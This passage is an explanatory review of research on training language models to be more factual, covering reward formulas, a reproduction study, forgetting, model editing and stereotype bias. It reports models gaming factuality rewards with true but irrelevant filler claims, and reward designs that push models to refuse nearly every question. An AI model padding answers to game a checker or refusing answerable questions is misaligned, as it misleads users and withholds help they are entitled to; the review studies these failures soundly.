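DPO requires pairs of answers, but Huang and Chen use a related method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. This lets them label single sentences too, and a sentence counts as good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. The model can then learn which part of an answer was wrong. After each round of training, the model writes new answers for the next round, so the labels reflect its current mistakes. The evidence comes from Wikipedia, and Huang and Chen note that a claim Wikipedia supports isn't always true.

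Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, put precision and quantity into one formula. Their method, which later researchers call FactGRPO, trains a model to reason before it answers. A program called VeriScore extracts the checkable claims from the answer and compares them with Google search results. The reward is

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μw

where w is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

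The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 gets 9/11, or 0.82, while one with 18 out of 20 gets 18/21, or 0.86, even though both have a precision of 90%. The second term adds an explicit bonus for detail, and λ controls its size.

### True claims about the wrong subject

A model rewarded for making more true claims can increase its reward with claims that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

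The third term in the reward is meant to prevent this. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the terms and had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
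| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |

The model with the best factuality figures wrote the least useful answers. This is reward hacking, and the first two columns alone don't show it. Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and relevance in their main model, setting λ to 0 and μ to 0.1. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's, it made 23% more supported claims, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers. They used different models for the training reward and the final evaluation, which makes overfitting to one checker less likely, but no people checked the results.

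With a weight of 0.1 on the relevance term, a model can still raise its reward by padding its answers. Suppose it gets only 5 of 10 claims about someone right, for a factual score of 5/11, or 0.45. Adding ten true statements about the person's profession raises the score to 15/21, or 0.71. This gain of 0.26 is more than twice what the model could lose through the relevance term. The incentive to pad is strongest when the original answer is least accurate, since the same padding would add only 0.09 to the score of an answer with 9 of 10 claims correct.

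*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that might leave less room for this. One part of the reward measures how much of a checklist the answer covers. The checklist contains verified facts that the model knew before training. The checklist for Leon Wildes would presumably not include facts about immigration law. Two other parts reward accuracy on the checklist's subjects and discourage false claims beyond the checklist.

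### Points for "I don't know"

Some methods reward models for abstaining, although Kalai and colleagues found that most benchmarks don't. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on questions with known answers. A correct answer earns 2 points, an explicit refusal 1, and a wrong answer −1. The response gains or loses another point for its format. The reward also includes the share of factual claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports, to discourage the model from reaching the right answer through invented facts.

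If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for its answer is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Abstaining always earns 1, so answering has a higher expected reward only if p is above two-thirds. At 50% confidence, answering earns 0.5 on average, and at 90% it earns 1.7. Subtracting 1 from every outcome gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstention and −2 for a mistake, which is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a threshold of two-thirds.

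KnowRL and FactGRPO both use versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. For example, if three of four attempts at a hard question are wrong and score −1 each, and the fourth is "I don't know" and scores 1, the average is −0.5. The abstention is 1.5 points above the average, so it becomes more likely.

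KnowRL's main result is on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions with short answers. A 7-billion-parameter model's rate of wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. On the 300 test questions, this works out to five correct answers both before and after training. The model had learned to decline some of the questions it used to get wrong. That is an improvement for anyone who would have believed the wrong answers, but the model still answered 178 questions and got 173 of them wrong. With a threshold of two-thirds, it should have declined nearly all of them.

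The credit for refusals seems to matter much more than the checks on reasoning. When Ren and colleagues trained the model with only the format reward, its error rate was 74.0%. Adding the factual reward raised this to 80.7%, while adding the correctness reward instead, which includes the credit for refusals, lowered it to 60.7%. When they kept the full reward but penalised refusals as heavily as mistakes, the error rate was 78.7%.

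*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to estimate in advance what a model knows. The model answers each training question several times, and the method measures how consistent the answers are and how widely their meanings vary. Each question then gets one of four labels, based on whether the model seems to have the knowledge and whether its answer reflects it. The method adds the label to the prompt and uses it to set the reward at +2, +1, −1 or −2 points. A final stage revises the answer using retrieved documents. The reported gain in precision on questions the model seems to know averages about ten points for Llama 3 8B, but only 1.2 without the retrieval stage, so most of the gain comes from giving the model evidence when it answers and little comes from the reward.

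### Rebuilding five methods

The five sets of published results are hard to compare because the teams used different models, questions and judges. Amatya, Setty and colleagues reported the first independent reproduction of all five methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, as closely as the released materials allowed.

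| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME: win rate against standard post-training (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained: change in F1@100 (points) | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model: correct SimpleQA answers among those attempted (%) | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
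| FAITH, without retrieval: mean gain in precision (points) | +1.2 | +0.3 |

None of the methods reproduced in full, but some failures are weaker evidence against the original claims than others. FLAME still beat standard post-training on factuality, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. Helpfulness also dropped, contrary to the original claim. Amatya and colleagues had to replace the reward models, which Lin and colleagues never released, and a judge that OpenAI had retired, so they can't tell whether the method or the substitutions caused the drop.

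FactAlign's released model beat the model it started from by 2.7 points. The retrained version became worse, but its training left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in. Huang and Chen also found a small drop when they left that data out. The gain may therefore depend on the general data as well as the factual labels.

KnowRL training raised the model's accuracy on SimpleQA because the measure excludes refusals, but the number of correct answers fell. Before training, the model refused 10.2% of 500 questions and answered nine of the remaining 449 correctly (2.0%). The released model refused 93.0% and answered two of the remaining 35 correctly (5.7%).

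Amatya and colleagues also trained KnowRL themselves. In four runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of training questions, which is close to what the reward favours for a weak model and hard questions. In a fifth run, which used the paper's lower learning rate after fine-tuning on examples, the model ended up refusing 0.2%. The same reward can apparently lead to near-total refusal or almost none, depending on the training settings.

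The FactGRPO result is the weakest evidence against a method, because the run had only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number. Amatya and colleagues correctly predicted that the gain would be far smaller. The FAITH run also had reduced training. Its model never learned to abstain, although the method had classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown to the model.

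### One model and four tests

In the second part of the study, Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and evaluated each with the same four tests. Two require long answers: biographies, and responses to general instructions that call for facts. The other two are SimpleQA and TruthfulQA.

TruthfulQA is the most relevant benchmark for the choice between facts and observed usage because it asks about popular misconceptions. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published its 817 questions in 2022. Researchers score it in several ways that aren't interchangeable. Tan and colleagues used multiple choice, and Ren and colleagues measured how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Amatya and colleagues had GPT-4o grade free answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

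| Method | SimpleQA: correct (%) | SimpleQA: declined (%) | TruthfulQA: correct (%) | Biographies: claims per answer | Biographies: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2 |
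| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 |

No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model, meaning the one without the factuality training. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost 18.5 points and FAITH lost 24.6, while the small differences for the other three could easily be due to chance. FAITH's precision on biographies is the highest in the table, but its typical biography was about three words long. FactGRPO attempted three times as many of the 1,000 SimpleQA questions as the untrained model did, so it got 18 more right but also about 380 more wrong.

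One statistically significant gain came from answers of normal length. FactGRPO's F1 score on biographies, counting only relevant claims, rose from 0.325 to 0.342. The gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues slightly raised the number of facts that count as a complete answer.

The big losses came from the fine-tuning on example answers that precedes the rewards. FLAME, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH all begin with this fine-tuning, and Amatya and colleagues also tested the models after that stage alone. FactGRPO's model already scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA, and FAITH's scored 16.5%. The rewards then changed accuracy on the short questions by at most 0.7 points. FAITH's examples are short answers from question sets, and after training on them the model gave short answers to everything.

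The rewards may have had little effect because the training was too light. Amatya and colleagues trained small adapters, which add a limited number of new parameters, and left the model's own weights unchanged. They also used smaller training budgets than the original teams. The model trained with FLAME scored slightly lower on FLAME's own reward than the untrained model did, so the experiment didn't properly test whether raising that reward improves factuality.

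FLAME had another disadvantage in this comparison. Its central idea is that a model should learn from its own answers, but Llama 3.1 8B was trained on answers that Llama 2 70B had written for the earlier reproduction. Lin and colleagues' pilot experiment suggests that such a substitution could do harm.

Each method also had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. All four tests are in English. Amatya and Setty work partly at Factiverse, a fact-checking company that might benefit from the conclusion that training alone doesn't make models reliable. They have released their code, data and trained models, so others can check their work. They also contacted all five original teams about discrepancies between the papers and the released materials, but only the FAITH team replied before the study was written. That team supplied missing data for the retrieval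 stage and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that these methods will improve a new model without careful tuning. It is weaker evidence about how well they work at full strength or in larger models. Of the five original teams, only Lin and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues report that KnowRL also reduced errors in a model with 14 billion parameters.

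### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues use "filler" to mean claims that are true but irrelevant to the question. When their first FactGRPO model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, its answer began with a disclaimer that it might have no information about him, followed by a statement that garden designers consider climate and soil, and the names of some famous ones. The answer received 0.93 out of 1 for the factual part of the reward. When the model was asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67.

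These examples come from a run that accidentally left out the relevance term. A second run included it and produced almost the same results. The judge preferred the trained model's answer in about a third of cases, which added only about 0.03 to an average reward of roughly 0.3. In both runs, answers with more filler earned higher rewards.

The study calls this reward hacking, and the reward clearly favours filler, but the training doesn't seem to have produced much more of it. FactGRPO's biographies had about 1.1 filler claims each, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model, and its answers to general instructions had 4.4, compared with 4.0. Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used ten times as much training, are better evidence that a model will learn to pad its answers if the reward doesn't discourage it.

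Filler also inflates precision scores. When Amatya and colleagues counted only relevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions for every method that gave long answers. These figures are upper limits, because the model that judged relevance was too strict. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 300 claims by hand and agreed with only 55% of the model's decisions to remove a claim.

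### The judge's effect on the score

Replacing GPT-4o as the judge with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA. The untrained model's score rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, more than twice the gain from any method. FactGRPO (29.4%) and FAITH (18.6%) still showed large losses under the new judge, so those losses don't depend on the choice of judge. A gain of 2 or 3 points on this test would mean little if different judges graded the two models.

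VeriScore is also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same answers, it extracted an identical list of claims less than half the time. It sometimes counted near-duplicate claims separately or treated a bare song title as a claim. Switching its evidence from web search to Wikipedia changed the scores more than switching methods did.

In the hand-labelled sample, where the two researchers agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A reward with this fault would rarely reinforce an invented claim, but it would often penalise one that the evidence supports. Over many rounds of training, a model could learn to leave out true statements that are hard to verify.

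## What factuality training costs in general ability

Training that reduces factual errors can also make a model worse at reasoning, writing code or following instructions. PretrainRL, for example, weakened a small model's reasoning, and a model trained with the rebuilt version of FLAME gave less helpful answers than one given standard post-training. These losses have several possible causes. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so changing them to add one fact can disturb others. Narrow training examples can teach their format along with their content, which is how FAITH's model learned to write three-word biographies. A reward for caution can also teach a model to refuse questions it could have answered.

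### Learning facts that a model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions made from Wikidata triples, such as "Where is Paris located?" They first tested which answers the model already knew by asking each question after ten different sets of examples. Each time, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was true of 36% of the facts. Another 24% were "highly known", meaning that the model's most likely answer was right every time.

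They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size from different kinds of fact and tested the models on other questions. The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the models had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm up to that point, but they did damage when training continued for 50 passes, by which time the models had learned the whole set.

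| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Accuracy on all test questions, at the peak → after 50 passes (%) | Accuracy on highly known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Only random samples ever right | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

After memorising only unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known facts wrong, even though every answer in its training set was true.

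Across all the mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula predicted accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the same for unknown facts. If half of the set is unknown facts, learning all of them lowers the score by about 4 points. Gekhman and colleagues also found a smaller drop on question types missing from the training set, so learning where an obscure place is can make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

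Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but the model then learns few of the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". With half of the set relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong. A model trained on the real answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. The experiment used one model and short factual questions, so it provides no evidence about reasoning or writing.

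### Why new facts disturb old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced this result in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), using Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

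One experiment tested three explanations for why models forget old facts when trained on new ones. The model might be learning to answer whether or not it knows, it might be running out of room, or the new facts might interfere with old ones that it represents similarly. The experiment trained models on invented facts about places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". A habit of guessing or a lack of room should do the same damage in both cases. The codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts, while the realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply as more were added, which suggests interference. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

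This is good evidence for interference between similar facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Interference is a problem for correcting a model's errors, because the corrections usually concern things that resemble what the model already knows.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first was to train only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and freeze the rest. The model then kept 93% accuracy on the old facts but learned only 1% of the new ones. The second, self-distillation, adds a KL penalty, similar to the one used in RLHF, when the model's predictions move away from those of a frozen copy. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts as before and lost only about 2 points on the old ones.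 Limiting changes to the weights worked much less well.

Self-distillation also helped on 15,000 ordinary instructions. Compared with standard fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts ended 1.7 points below its peak instead of 7.4, and a judge rated the model's answers slightly higher. However, the new facts in these experiments mostly filled gaps in the model's knowledge. A penalty for departing from old predictions might also help preserve a strongly learned misconception, such as the one about bats.

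### Repeating facts in pretraining

Developers can also insert facts during pretraining. In the bats example, raising the true claim's probability to 0.90 took the equivalent of 600 extra true texts. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much such repetition a model can tolerate.

Researchers trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on 58 billion tokens of educational web pages, after removing passages that mentioned the test facts. They turned 28,108 Wikidata triples into sentences such as "The capital of X is Y" and inserted each one between 10 and 10,000 times. If each sentence is about ten tokens long, the insertions made up between 0.005% and 5% of the text.

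The test gave the model four possible answers to a question and checked whether it found the right one most probable. Recall improved with repetition up to a point and then fell, eventually below that of a model that had never seen the sentences. Lv and colleagues call this memory collapse. The curve that fitted best was

P(F) = a F^b e^(−cF)

where P is recall, F is the number of times each fact appears, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. It peaks at F = b/c. (The curve can't hold for very large F, because it falls towards zero, while guessing among four answers would give 25%.)

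The density at which recall collapses depends on the model and the amount of text. Larger models recalled more at a given number of repetitions, but their recall peaked at fewer repetitions, so a number that suits a small model could be too high for a large one. With 75 or 100 billion tokens of text, recall peaked at more repetitions. Lv and colleagues propose using experiments on small models to predict the best number of repetitions for a large one, although they didn't test the prediction above 3 billion parameters.

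They describe the collapse as harmful to generalisation as well as memory, but they measured only recall of the inserted facts, so the experiment can't show whether the models also became worse at reasoning or following instructions.

### Editing facts in a finished model

Model editing changes a fact by altering the weights directly, typically by calculating an update ΔW for part of the network and adding it to the weights W. Developers usually check that the edited model gives the new answer, even when the question is rephrased, and that its unrelated answers don't change.

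These checks can miss serious damage. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tried four editing methods on GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models, then tested the models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, dialogue, summarising and judging sentiment. A single edit with a method called KN, which changed less than 1% of the parameters, reduced the first Llama model's scores to nearly zero on every task. ROME, a more careful method, damaged the models gradually as edits accumulated.

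Gu and colleagues argue that editing harms general abilities because it changes the model's weights too much. After ROME had made one edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the weights it updates had changed by more than 7.7%, and after 15 edits, 73% had. They then tried applying only the 40% of each update with the largest relative changes, which left the other weights unchanged. The edits remained over 94% as effective, and most of the tested abilities suffered less, though sentiment analysis remained a problem.

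The "facts" in these edits were plausible alternative answers from another language model, so the edited models weren't necessarily more accurate. The study therefore measures how much general ability a model loses when editing changes its answers, whether or not the changes are corrections.

Newer editing methods seem to do much less damage. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports stable results after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also reports that the models kept more of their language, mathematics and coding ability than with earlier methods. *BetaEdit* (2026) makes a similar claim. It attributes earlier failures to methods that tried to change the weights only in directions that wouldn't affect existing knowledge, but could only approximate those directions.

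Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *More Edits, More Stable* that the longest-lasting editing methods all rescale each update using statistics from previous updates. Without this step, the model collapses immediately. Editing therefore need not cause the damage that Gu and colleagues found. Even so, 10,000 edits would cover only about 0.05% of the 20.6 million triples in KEPLER's graph.

### A reward for answers without errors

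The best evidence that a model can become more factual without losing its other skills comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). (FactGRPO is by a different Chen.) The method retrieves web documents related to a question, and a language model checks the whole answer against them, giving a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. An answer of "I don't know" also earns 1, because it contradicts nothing.

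This removes the incentive to pad, because adding true filler can't make up for a mistake, but it creates an incentive to write less. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims has a 59% chance of being free of errors, and one with 20 claims has only a 12% chance. A model that refused every question would make no errors and so get the maximum reward.

The KL penalty discourages this. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that infinitely many models can achieve the highest score under a yes-or-no reward. As the KL penalty becomes very small, the best solution approaches one of them, the original model restricted to its acceptable answers. Suppose the original model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a wrong one 60% and "I don't know" 10%. Restricted to right answers and "I don't know", it would be right 75% of the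 time and abstain 25%.

Actual training doesn't always get there. When Chen and colleagues set β, the weight on the penalty, to 0.001, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. (The test presumably used their smaller model, since they trained the larger one successfully at 0.001.)

They compared the binary reward with a continuous one, the share of an answer's claims that VeriScore accepts, which resembles FactGRPO's reward. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

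| Measure | Original | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers (%) | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong answers to short questions (%) | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 62.4 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.8 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
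| HumanEval (coding) | 83.5 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The binary reward shortened answers mostly by removing errors. The average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). On PopQA, the model declined 55.2% of the questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to answer every question, it did as well as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts it now declined to give. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, lost half a point on the ten-test average and 2.4 points on BBH.

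Chen and colleagues stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, and then reported results on those same benchmarks. The general scores therefore make the training look safer than it is, because the binary method had little chance to show a large loss. A more informative comparison is between the two rewards, where the model with the continuous reward lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score even though its training stopped after about half as many steps as the binary model's.

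The reward can also miss made-up details. If a model invents a detail about an obscure person and no retrieved document mentions it, nothing contradicts it. The gains persisted on the biography test, which was stricter because it counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it.

It is unclear whether anyone has independently reproduced these results. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods, but the binary reward was not among them. Their shortened run of FactGRPO is a reason for caution, since the average reward rose by only 0.014 while individual batches varied by as much as 0.9.

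A second favourable result comes from *FARCA* (2026), whose method tries to reward the accurate parts of a model's reasoning separately from the inaccurate parts. In two models with about 3 billion parameters, the method reportedly improved factuality and gave the best mathematics scores among the methods compared. These figures are self-reported too.

### Mathematics training that discourages "I don't know"

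Conversely, training a model to reason can make it less honest about what it can't answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0, so the reward favoured guessing over abstaining, like most of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined.

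Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% after training. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar pattern with factual questions. Models rewarded only for correct answers appear never to have abstained, and one of them got 43.7% of the questions in one test set wrong.

Shi and colleagues found a remedy that required changing only 10% of the training problems. They replaced these with problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to them. One such problem stated that a clock's hands form an angle and then asked for "the previous angle". After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable mathematics problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located,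 although the training had contained only mathematics.

The remedy reduced the same model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 90% to 85%, and on a set of 40 competition problems from 57% to 50%. In some models, accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. When the share was half, Llama 3.1 8B's average on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%. Part of the loss may come from bad examples, because a check by hand found that about 13% of the problems o3-mini altered were not properly unanswerable. Rewarding refusal on a problem that has a solution trains the model to refuse problems it should answer.

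The 99% figure is also not enough on its own, because a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on answerable mathematics but not on answerable factual questions, so they can't rule out that the model had become too cautious about facts in general.

### Fiction, role-play and other people's beliefs

These studies tested a fairly narrow range of skills. Gekhman and Lv measured only factual recall, and Shi measured mathematics and refusals. Kaplan added one test of general chat. Gu's eight tasks included dialogue and summarising, and Chen's ten covered chat, instructions, knowledge, reasoning and code. None of the studies reports a separate score for writing fiction, playing a character or describing what other people believe.

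A preference for facts seems most likely to harm those skills, because each of them sometimes requires a model to write something false. A novelist might want a character who is sure that bats are blind, and a historian might want a fair account of a medical theory that nobody now accepts. Chen and colleagues' checker reads the user's request along with the answer, so it could allow for such cases. But they selected training requests whose answers contained checkable facts, which probably excluded most fiction. That would leave the KL penalty as the main protection for these skills, and without a test nobody knows how well it works.

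Variety matters for fiction too, and a model can lose it without doing worse on tests with one correct answer. Dymetman notes that models trained on automatic checks often produce a narrower range of answers and sometimes cover fewer correct solutions over many attempts than the original model. Lee and colleagues' factuality training also made their models' text less diverse.

A test of whether a model can report common beliefs would be easy to build. It could ask whether bats are blind, and then what people commonly say about bats' eyesight. A model that had simply unlearned the misconception would get the first question right and the second wrong.

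## Whether a truth objective removes social bias

A truth objective is any form of training that rewards a model for agreeing with the world. Whether it would remove a particular prejudice depends on how that prejudice relates to the facts. Biased associations can be:

- **False.** People often write that drivers from a certain town are dangerous, but the town's accident record is average.
- **Exaggerated.** Text pairs nurses with women 95% of the time, but women are 85% of nurses.
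- **Accurate.** Women really are 85% of nurses, and someone uses that figure to guess one particular woman's job.

(The town and the percentages are made up.)

Suppose a truth objective worked perfectly, so that every probability in the model matched the world. The drivers would lose their bad reputation, and the figure for nurses would fall from 95% to 85% and stop there, because 85% is correct. Nothing in the objective would discourage the model from applying that figure to an individual.

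Real methods may not even correct the exaggeration. Fact-checking rewards score claims one at a time, and a story in which a nurse picks up her coat contains no false claim. If 95 of 100 such texts are about women, every one of them can be true while the collection is misleading. To correct the proportion, developers need a target for the proportion itself, such as labour statistics. If they added this target to the pretraining loss with a weight of w, the best probability would be

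q = (0.95 + 0.85w) / (1 + w)

A weight of 1 gives 0.90, and a weight of 9 gives 0.86.

*It is not About Bias but Discrimination* (Yun, Wagner and Heilinger, 2024) cites a comparison of language models with Norwegian employment statistics, in which the models tended to treat gender-balanced occupations as male-dominated.

### Guessing one person's job

Suppose a clinic employs 100 nurses and 100 other people, and half of the others are women. A model has to guess an employee's job from their gender alone.

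| | Model that believes 95% | Model that believes 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a woman is a nurse | 66% | 63% |
| Chance that a man is a nurse | 9% | 23% |

The correction hardly changes the estimate for women but more than doubles the estimate for men. Male nurses benefit most, because the exaggerated figure made them seem a third as common as they are.

However, the correction makes no difference when the model must give the more likely answer. Both models predict that every woman is a nurse and that no man is. These predictions are right for 135 people and wrong for 65 (the 50 women with other jobs and the 15 male nurses). The more truthful model still predicts that a woman who works there as a doctor is a nurse.

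She might benefit if the model could abstain. With the 90% confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues use as an example, the truthful model would not guess anyone's job. The exaggerating model would abstain for women but still answer that every man has some other job, because it assigns that a 91% probability. But if gender predicted the job with 99% accuracy, even a perfectly truthful model would guess again.

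### Whether stereotypes are wrong because they are false

If stereotypes were wrong only because they were false, a perfect truth objective would solve the problem completely. The philosopher Erin Beeghly calls this explanation of why stereotypes are wrong the falsity hypothesis. In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly (2021) argues that philosophers should abandon it, while noting that it is often one of the first reasons people give for not relying on stereotypes.

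Her objections are partly empirical. Some psychologists think that many stereotypes are fairly accurate. Jussim et al. (2018), in *Unasked Questions*, call stereotype accuracy "one of the largest and most replicable effects in all of social psychology", although they acknowledge that many of their colleagues ignore the evidence or consider it unimportant. Even if they are wrong about most stereotypes, the falsity hypothesis fails if a few are accurate and still wrong to use.

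Her other objections are ameliorative, meaning they concern which understanding of stereotypes would best serve purposes such as justice. In the clinic example, if a stereotype had to be false before anyone could object to it, a doctor whose patients kept taking her for a nurse would first have to prove that most women there weren't nurses, and she would fail. Beeghly prefers a theory that combines her earlier work on stereotypes in individual minds with the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's work on stereotypes in culture.

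Accurate stereotypes can also lead to bad judgements. Madva's *From Falsehood to Truth, and From Truth to Error* reviews a book in which the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot argues that true stereotypes often lead people into error, while false ones sometimes lead them to the truth. At the clinic, relying on the accurate figure leads to 65 wrong guesses. But a patient who wrongly thought that half of all nurses were men might be quicker to believe a man who said he was one.

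A natural alternative is that stereotyping is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. Resnik's reply about the bank that ignored everything about an applicant except their group is close to this view. Beeghly, in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, argues that the theory is inadequate on any interpretation. One difficulty is that many people accept some treatment of this kind, such as insurers charging young drivers more without checking how well each of them drives.

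The legal scholar Deborah Hellman's theory of discrimination can separate the two cases. She holds that discrimination is wrong "when and because it is demeaning". Yun and colleagues, who apply the theory to language models, explain that a demeaning act must express the view that someone is inferior, and whoever does it must have enough power for this to lower the person's standing. Neither a bad intention nor an actual effect is necessary, so the theory can cover a program that has no intentions.

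Taking a woman doctor for a nurse arguably treats her as inferior, because people long assumed that women couldn't be doctors, whereas charging young drivers a higher insurance premium doesn't mark them as inferior. The same reasoning could explain why Resnik objects to guessing from a dress but not from blue clothing. Other philosophers disagree with Hellman about what makes discrimination wrong. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks it is wrong because it leaves people worse off, and Sophia Moreau thinks it is wrong because it denies them freedoms that others have. But a decision based on a perfectly accurate statistic could be wrong under any of these theories.

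Yun and colleagues' main example is a 2021 study by Li Lucy and David Bamman of stories written by GPT-3. Each prompt was a sentence from contemporary English fiction that mentioned a main character. Female characters tended to appear with family, emotions and body parts, and male characters with politics, war, sports and crime. A collection of stories can show this pattern without containing any factual errors for a fact-checker to correct.

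Yun and colleagues also describe two opposite goals for a language model, using names from Deery and Bailey (2022). Models in "Dilemma Land" describe the world accurately, including its injustices, while models in "Fantasy Land" describe it as it ought to be. A truth objective aims for the first, and most debiasing aims for the second. Yun and colleagues insist that aiming for accuracy is also a moral choice, because it assumes that reproducing the present state of the world is desirable. Hellman's theory doesn't depend on either goal, but it would be hard to turn into a reward, since people disagree about what is demeaning and the answer depends on history.

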